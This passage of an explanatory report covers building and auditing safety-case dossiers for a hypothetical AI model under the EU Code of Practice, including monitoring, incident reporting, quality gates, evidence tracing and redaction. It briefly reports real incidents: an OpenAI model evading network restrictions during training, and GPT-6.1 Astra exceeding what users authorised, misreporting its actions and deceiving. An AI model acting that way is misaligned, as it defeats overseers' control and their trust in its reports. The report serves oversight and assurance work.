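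The Code doesn't require a number, an owner or a deadline for each condition. A developer could write "the safeguards become materially less effective", and it might never be clear whether this had happened. M's developer can avoid this by copying the triggers from its table into the Model Report. It also needs to set its own deadline for updates, because the Code only requires them "within a reasonable amount of time". After confirming an update, the developer normally has five business days to give it to the AI Office.

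Measure 7.6 lists other reasons for an update that a developer could miss if it monitored only its own model, including a serious incident or near miss with a similar model and a development that undermines the original tests. If a novice got past similar safeguards on a rival's API, M's team should ask whether the same method would work on M.

When risks are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires steps that include withdrawing or recalling the model if necessary. Updating the report does not protect anyone from the remaining risk, so the actions in M's table start with changes to the service and leave the paperwork for later.

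### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly led to.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
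| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Exceptional circumstances can justify a delay. The Code uses "business days" for some other deadlines but only "days" here, so a team should assume that weekends count. If an insurer emails M's developer on Friday evening about a serious break-in, the first report would be due by Wednesday evening, so someone needs to check that inbox over the weekend.

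The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. It doesn't have to include a root cause analysis, so the developer shouldn't wait for one. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

These rules may give a developer with a long queue of alerts more time to report than a well-staffed team would have. If nobody reads an alert for three weeks, the developer may not be aware of the incident during that time, and the deadline may not have started. M's developer should record when each alert arrived and when someone read it, so that an auditor can see the delay.

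### Privacy and retention

On M's figures, staff would read about 495 harmless conversations a day, or roughly 180,000 a year. Some will contain medical questions or business secrets. The Code suggests privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata, such as the time and length of a conversation. M's developer could also hide customers' names until a reviewer confirms misuse, and show reviewers only the flagged passage.

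Each of these protections makes some misuse harder to recognise. The main defeater of C3 is that misuse looks like ordinary security work. For example, a passage about breaking into an office network could come from an intruder or from a tester the office hired, and reviewers often need the rest of the conversation to tell which. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to start with the passage and record a reason before opening the rest.

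Deleting conversations protects customers too, but it limits how far back the developer can search. Anthropic could review the contractor traffic only because it still had the raw transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have checked about one-eleventh of the period. Keeping only flagged conversations would not have helped, because the failure stopped the system from recording flags.

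M's developer could delete most conversations after 30 days and keep a random 1 percent for a year under tighter access. If monitoring missed ten malicious conversations a day for eleven months, the sample would contain about 33 of them. The team could learn from these that misuse had occurred and roughly how common it was, but it couldn't identify most of the attackers.

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep documentation relevant to serious incidents for at least five years, subject to other EU law. The monitoring lead should therefore be able to exempt conversations from deletion as soon as someone suspects a serious incident. Some customers' contracts may forbid the developer to keep their conversations at all. The classifier can still screen these conversations as they happen, but the dossier should state what share of traffic the developer can't search later.

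### Open-weight models

If the developer published M's weights, people could run the model on their own computers, and the developer would receive no logs. C2 would fail, because users could switch off the classifiers and train away the refusals. The case for release would then depend on C1, which M's benchmark result didn't establish, so the current dossier wouldn't support releasing the weights.

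Developers of open models can still search public sources for traces of misuse, set up channels for anonymous reports and work with independent researchers, all of which the Code gives as examples. These methods can show that people have misused a model, but usually after the harm has occurred. They are also likely to miss a small break-in whose victim never learns which model the attacker used.

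The Code also mentions staged access, in which a developer first offers the model through an API, then widens access as monitoring results come in. This gives the developer some telemetry before it publishes anything. But people on an API use the model with its safeguards on, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what others would do with a modified copy.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no action in M's table would work on their copies. The developer could warn likely victims, offer tools that help defenders, or hold back its next model, but it couldn't withdraw this one. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore needs evidence strong enough to cover misuse that it may never see and couldn't stop.

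## What stops the dossier from becoming a polished summary?

Most people who approve a release will read a summary of the dossier, and qualifications tend to disappear when someone shortens a text. On Model M's benchmark card, the result "neither establishes nor refutes" C1.2. Without anyone lying, this might become "M showed limited hacking ability" in a report and "M can't hack" on a slide. Quality gates can catch these changes if each gate has a definite test and someone who can stop the release when the dossier fails.

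The test should be hard to pass with an empty answer. Asking "Is the evidence adequate?" is nearly useless because a tired team can always answer yes. McCaslin and colleagues had the same problem when they designed their reporting standard, STREAM. They avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developer built an evaluation, and asked for specifics, such as the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

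### The gates in order

M's developer uses eight gates. As before, all details about M are invented.

| Gate | Test | Failure it catches | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | The scope and every claim have a version number and date, and the register shows all later changes | Claims that drift to fit the results | Dossier lead |
| 2. Configuration | The model's hash, system prompt, tools and safeguard settings match the release, or someone has justified each difference | Good results for a different product | Release engineer |
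| 3. Criteria | The file of success criteria is older than the first log entry of the test | Limits that someone chose after seeing the score | Assurance lead |
| 4. Links | Every statement leads to a claim, a card and raw logs, and goes no further than the card's interpretation | Overstatement and missing evidence | Assurance lead |
| 5. Omissions | Every test run has a place in the dossier | Awkward results that nobody mentioned | Assurance lead |
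| 6. Monitoring | A planted request on every route leads to the planned action in time | A plan that exists only on paper | Monitoring lead |
| 7. Challenge | Someone with no stake in the release has written objections, and the claim owners have answered them | Assumptions that the whole team shares | The challenger, until every objection has an answer |
| 8. Sign-off | A named executive has accepted the remaining risks, with any dissent attached | A decision that nobody owns | Chief executive |

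The assurance lead reports to the board's risk committee, so the head of product can't overrule a failed gate. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, describes a similar separation. A signatory can satisfy it, for example, by assigning an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products to monitor risk management, and having someone else assure the board or another independent body that the process is adequate.

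The team should run the Claims and Criteria gates before testing starts, then check at the end that nobody has changed anything without recording it. If it leaves all eight gates to the final week, it will discover many faults too late to fix them without delaying the launch. The team can still correct claims after freezing them. M's team has already narrowed C3 and limited C2 to three of the four steps in the threat model, and the register keeps the old wording beside the new.

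A monitoring plan can look complete and still fail because nobody acts quickly on an alert. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. An alert arrived after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. For the Monitoring gate, M's team therefore uses a rehearsal to measure how long the safeguards lead takes to switch off M's tools. The rehearsal also lets the team find out before launch if the lead lacks permission to do this.

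### From a sentence to its logs

Backward tracing starts from a sentence in the dossier and follows it to the evidence. M's draft summary states that M "cannot meaningfully help novices". The assurance lead checks it in four steps:

1. The sentence appears to express C1, the claim that M without safeguards can't materially help a novice.
2. C1 depends on C1.2, about getting into an office network, and the register links C1.2 to the benchmark card.
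3. According to the card, M solved 16 percent of the tasks, with an interval of 11.0 to 22.7 percent. The upper end had to be below 20 percent, so the result doesn't establish C1.2.
4. The card links to the logs of all 1,500 attempts, and the scoring programs reproduce the total of 24 solved tasks.

The sentence fails the Links gate at step 3, although all its links exist. Software that only looks for missing citations or broken links would have passed it, so the assurance lead has to judge whether the sentence matches the card's interpretation.

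The author of the summary might reply that the sentence was about M with its safeguards on. In that case it should cite C2, and "cannot" is still too strong, because the testers could not rule out attacks unlike the ones they tried. "Meaningfully" is also a problem. The register uses "materially", and the team had given that word a number for the trial with novices, while "meaningfully" could mean anything. The team rewrites the sentence:

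> Without its safeguards, M solved 24 of 150 tasks on breaking into simulated small offices (95 percent interval: 11.0 to 22.7 percent). This result does not rule out that M could materially help a novice, so the release relies on the safeguards, which testers failed to get past in 300 attempts after the last fix. The testers did not cover locking records or collecting payment.

An executive may reasonably complain that one short sentence has become four. The four can be shortened to "We have not shown that M can't help novices, so this release depends on its safeguards." This is about as easy to read as the original sentence, but it leads to a very different discussion.

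### From every test run to the dossier

Backward tracing can't reveal an omitted result, because it begins with what the authors chose to include. If they left out the worst test, every remaining sentence could still lead to accurate cards and complete logs. Forward tracing starts from a list of every test run and records where each one appears in the dossier, so an omitted run shows up as an entry with no location beside it.

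The list of test runs has to come from a source that the dossier's authors don't control. M's assurance lead uses the computing cluster's log, which records each job automatically, and finds 61 test runs. The dossier accounts for 57. Three of the other four crashed within minutes. In the fourth, M attempted 40 new tasks that involved breaking in through remote-access software and solved 14 (35 percent).

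The cyber evaluation lead had commissioned these tasks to follow up M's score of 15 out of 50 on remote access in the main benchmark. The run finished after the team had completed its cards, and nobody thought another card would change anything because C1 had already failed its criterion. But the result matters because M did equally well on fresh tasks, which makes luck a much weaker explanation for the earlier score. The interval for the new result runs from about 22 to 50 percent. The team writes a card, strengthens the open defeater of C1.2 and adds a sentence to the summary: "On 40 further remote-access tasks, M solved 14."

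A run doesn't have to appear in the main text. It can support a card, belong to an older checkpoint or go on a list of invalid runs with the reason. Someone other than the person who ran the test should decide whether it was invalid, or the list will become an easy way to hide bad results.

Computing records don't cover trials with people, outside evaluations or red-teaming, so the assurance lead also checks contracts and payments for traces of them. Forward tracing can't find a test that the team decided not to run. The best protection against that is the register's column listing the evidence needed for each claim, which the team filled in beforehand.

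Companies in other industries have left out evidence, with serious consequences. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An auditor who checked only the studies a company presented would struggle to discover this kind of omission.

### How many records should someone read?

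Reviewers don't have time to read all 1,500 of M's benchmark attempts, so they read a sample. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any particular records that materially affect the understanding of a risk. It also requires a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one.

Five random samples will usually reveal a common fault. If 40 percent of the attempts had ended in refusals, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in five samples would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. But five samples often miss anything uncommon. M succeeded in 7 percent of its attempts, so the chance that none of the five contains a successful break-in is 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent, and a reader who saw only those five might think M always fails. Five samples would miss a fault that affected one attempt in a hundred about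 95 percent of the time.

M's team therefore samples successes and failures separately. The assurance lead reads 10 successes to check that M really broke in, and 30 failures to look for crashes, refusals and missed break-ins. If one in ten failures had such a fault, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 96 percent of the time. If only one in a hundred did, the sample would probably include none, and the lead would have to read about 300 failures to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

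The person who ran the test shouldn't choose which logs to sample, because even someone with good intentions can be tempted to skip a log that looks confusing. The assurance lead instead picks them with a random-number program and records its starting value so anyone can draw the same sample again.

The summary has few enough statements for the assurance lead to check every one. M's summary has 40, and tracing each takes about 12 minutes, so checking them all takes a day. If a longer report contained 120 statements and 6 of them went further than their evidence, a random check of 20 would miss all six about a third of the time.

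### One document or several?

STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have one clear compilation of the evidence, so that important information doesn't "slip through the cracks".

The EU Code is more permissive. A Model Report can refer to reports and notifications that the AI Office has already received. Measure 10.1 also lets signatories keep records of processes and key decisions in several places until the AI Office asks for them. This allowance doesn't cover the Model Report, which must contain or reference the evaluation results and the reasons for proceeding. It also doesn't cover the detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, which signatories must keep up to date and retain for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

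The two rules have different purposes. STREAM is for outside readers who can't ask the developer for a missing file, whereas the AI Office can. An executive who has to decide by Friday is more like STREAM's readers. But copying everything into one file can create errors, because someone may correct a card and forget to update the copy.

M's team puts everything needed to judge the release into one document, including the unfavourable results, and links to a single master copy of the logs and configuration records. It also freezes a dated copy of those records at sign-off. Otherwise a link could lead to evidence that changed after the executive approved the release.

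### Who reviews, and who approves?

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with this feedback and any available outside comments, and make the final decision. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

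The board and the Trust must explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose. This stricter rule seems wise because in a close race every developer could make that argument about every release.

Outside reviewers have limited influence over the decision because Anthropic can act before they finish. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers and, since Anthropic updated the policy in April 2026, can also request a review. But reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so their review may expose a bad decision too late to prevent it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

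The policy has two further checks on procedure. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and a board member must be among the recipients if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the conclusions were right, so a company could pass it even if it made the wrong decision.

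Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI splits the evidence between a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how OpenAI has reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept it, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the details may have changed. Separate reports make it harder for strong safeguards to distract reviewers from a dangerous capability, but someone still has to check that both reports describe the same configuration.

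For M, the challenger is a colleague from another department who has four days to review the full dossier, including the list of 61 runs. The challenger can delay the release until each objection has a written answer, but can't demand a particular answer. A permanent veto would give one person more power than the chief executive, and developers would probably choose agreeable challengers.

The sign-off should record any remaining disagreement. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, three of eight members of a hypothetical safety team object to the risk rating. A panel of three outside experts reviews the dispute for three days and supports the majority by two to one. The chief executive and the head of safety then keep the rating, but respond to the objections by ordering an earlier re-evaluation and closer monitoring.

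M's sign-off page lists the evaluator's request for another week of elicitation, the untested fourth step and the remote-access result. Beside each item, the chief executive must write "accepted", "fix first" or "stop", with a reason. People who disagree write their own statements, because those who overruled them would probably make the objection sound weaker.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

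Developers rarely cancel a release over safety after announcing or planning it. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed on 28 September 2026 it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model, which was supposed to handle complex tasks with less human help, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

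Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two main reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not always tell them accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, though the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them.

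Mint reports that Jain told the Journal the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An average over all the tests could easily have hidden a moderate loss in honesty behind a large gain in persistence.

The decision is fairly strong evidence that bad results at OpenAI can reach someone with the power to stop a launch, even a day before the company's annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the process. OpenAI didn't name the two evaluations or say what scores would have been acceptable, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed to meet a standard set beforehand. OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to be cautious after a summer of security incidents.

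A cancelled release should still have a complete dossier, because the next version will probably share much of the cancelled model's training, and its evaluators will need to know exactly what went wrong. The Code seems to help little here, since a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report only by the time a model reaches the market. M's developer keeps the dossier whatever the decision, and if M is rejected, the assurance lead checks whether staff are still using it internally.

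### What can the public version leave out?

A full account of M's weaknesses would help attackers, so the public version can omit the attack transcripts, the context that the classifier lacked (finding F1), and the number of confirmed cases that triggers a response. It can also leave out trade secrets and customers' personal details. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for similar reasons and to meet legal duties, but the company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly.

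The policy also has a useful test for excessive redaction. A report is "significantly redacted" if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions, which means many people could notice a misleading public version. But criticising their employer may be risky, so their scrutiny doesn't replace outside review.

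Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories can remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

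A developer can often hide the dangerous detail and keep the information readers need. In a sample from McCaslin and colleagues, a test question about modifying a pathogen has its key terms blacked out, but readers can still see the kind of task, the approximate length of the answer and its difficulty relative to the other questions. M's public summary similarly states that testers covered three of the four steps in the threat model, without naming the missing one. It must also state that the developer did not establish C1, because that fact changes the conclusion a reader draws and gives an attacker no practical help.

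Where the missing details matter, third-party attestation can partly replace them. The developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publishes a statement about them, as STREAM allows. The value of the statement depends on what the third party did. "We reviewed the developer's process and found it reasonable" could follow an hour-long meeting. A better statement for M would be:

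> We read the full records of findings F1 and F2 and repeated each attack 20 times on the release configuration. None succeeded. We compared the dossier with the developer's list of test runs and found no unexplained omissions. We did not look for new attacks.

The third party needs the list of runs as well as the sensitive files, because otherwise it can vouch only for the records that the developer selected. It should also be independent. The Code's glossary defines an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, which goes beyond the three qualifications for evaluators in Appendix 3.5. This definition presumably lets the third party charge a fee, but not rely on the developer's next contract to stay in business.

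Even with a good attestation, readers have to trust one more organisation. They can't check the hidden evidence, and if the attester makes a mistake, outsiders may not find it. Using two attesters for the most important claim would help, though few organisations have the expertise.

### The lesson of the Nimrod

The most serious objection to all this comes from aviation. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

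He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since the type had flown for more than thirty years. Preparing the safety case became a matter of completing paperwork. BAE Systems, which drew it up, had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many there were. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without reading the reports properly.

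AI developers could repeat these mistakes. A team whose last five models caused no known disaster may assume that the sixth is also "safe anyway" and treat the dossier as the last form to complete before launch. More gates wouldn't necessarily help. The Nimrod project had a hazard log, an independent adviser and a formal acceptance process, so on paper it would have passed something like the Challenge and Sign-off gates.

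Haddon-Cave's answer was to keep safety cases but reform them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and making them shorter, easier to understand and more closely tied to the people who operate the aircraft. Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues likewise regard a case that merely confirms a decision as a failure of the method. These replies are reasonable, but they explain how to do the work well and do little to help an outsider recognise when a team has done it badly.

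Counting hazards would have helped with the Nimrod, because anyone who had to list each one and its status on the approval page could hardly have missed that most were unresolved. This is forward tracing applied to hazards, and M's sign-off page does the same for open defeaters and test runs. The page works only if the approver reads it, but one page of unresolved problems is much harder to overlook than a large set of reports.

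M's developer can also test the gates themselves. Before the challenger starts, the assurance lead plants ten errors in a copy of the dossier, such as a wrong configuration or a conclusion stronger than its card supports. Suppose the challenger finds seven of them, along with 14 real errors. If the planted errors were about as hard to find as the real ones, the challenger probably found about 70 percent of the real ones too, which means there were about 20 and about six remain. This estimate is rough, but a challenger who finds none of the ten has not read the dossier carefully enough.

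The gates take time from people who are usually in short supply. M's developer estimates the work as follows:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Dating and freezing the claims and criteria | 1 |
| Comparing configurations | 0.5 |
| Tracing 40 statements backward | 1 |
| Tracing 61 runs forward | 2 |
| Reading 40 sampled logs | 1 |
| Testing the monitoring on every route | 1 |
| The challenger's review | 4 |
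| Written answers from claim owners | 3 |
| Reading and discussion by three approvers | 3 |
| Total | 16.5 |

This is a little over a quarter of the time M's red-teamers spent. It would add about eight working days to the schedule, because the answers have to come after the objections. Software that gives every run an identifier when it starts could reduce the forward tracing to a few hours. Cutting the challenger's four days would save more time, but it would bring the process closest to what happened with the Nimrod.

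Deadlines can damage quality too. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, and it finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, which was sensible but allowed more time to pass between checks. For a single release, M's developer can avoid this trade-off by setting the launch date after the gates are complete. If it has already promised customers a date, the assurance lead should record that on the sign-off page, because everyone who worked on the dossier will have known about it.
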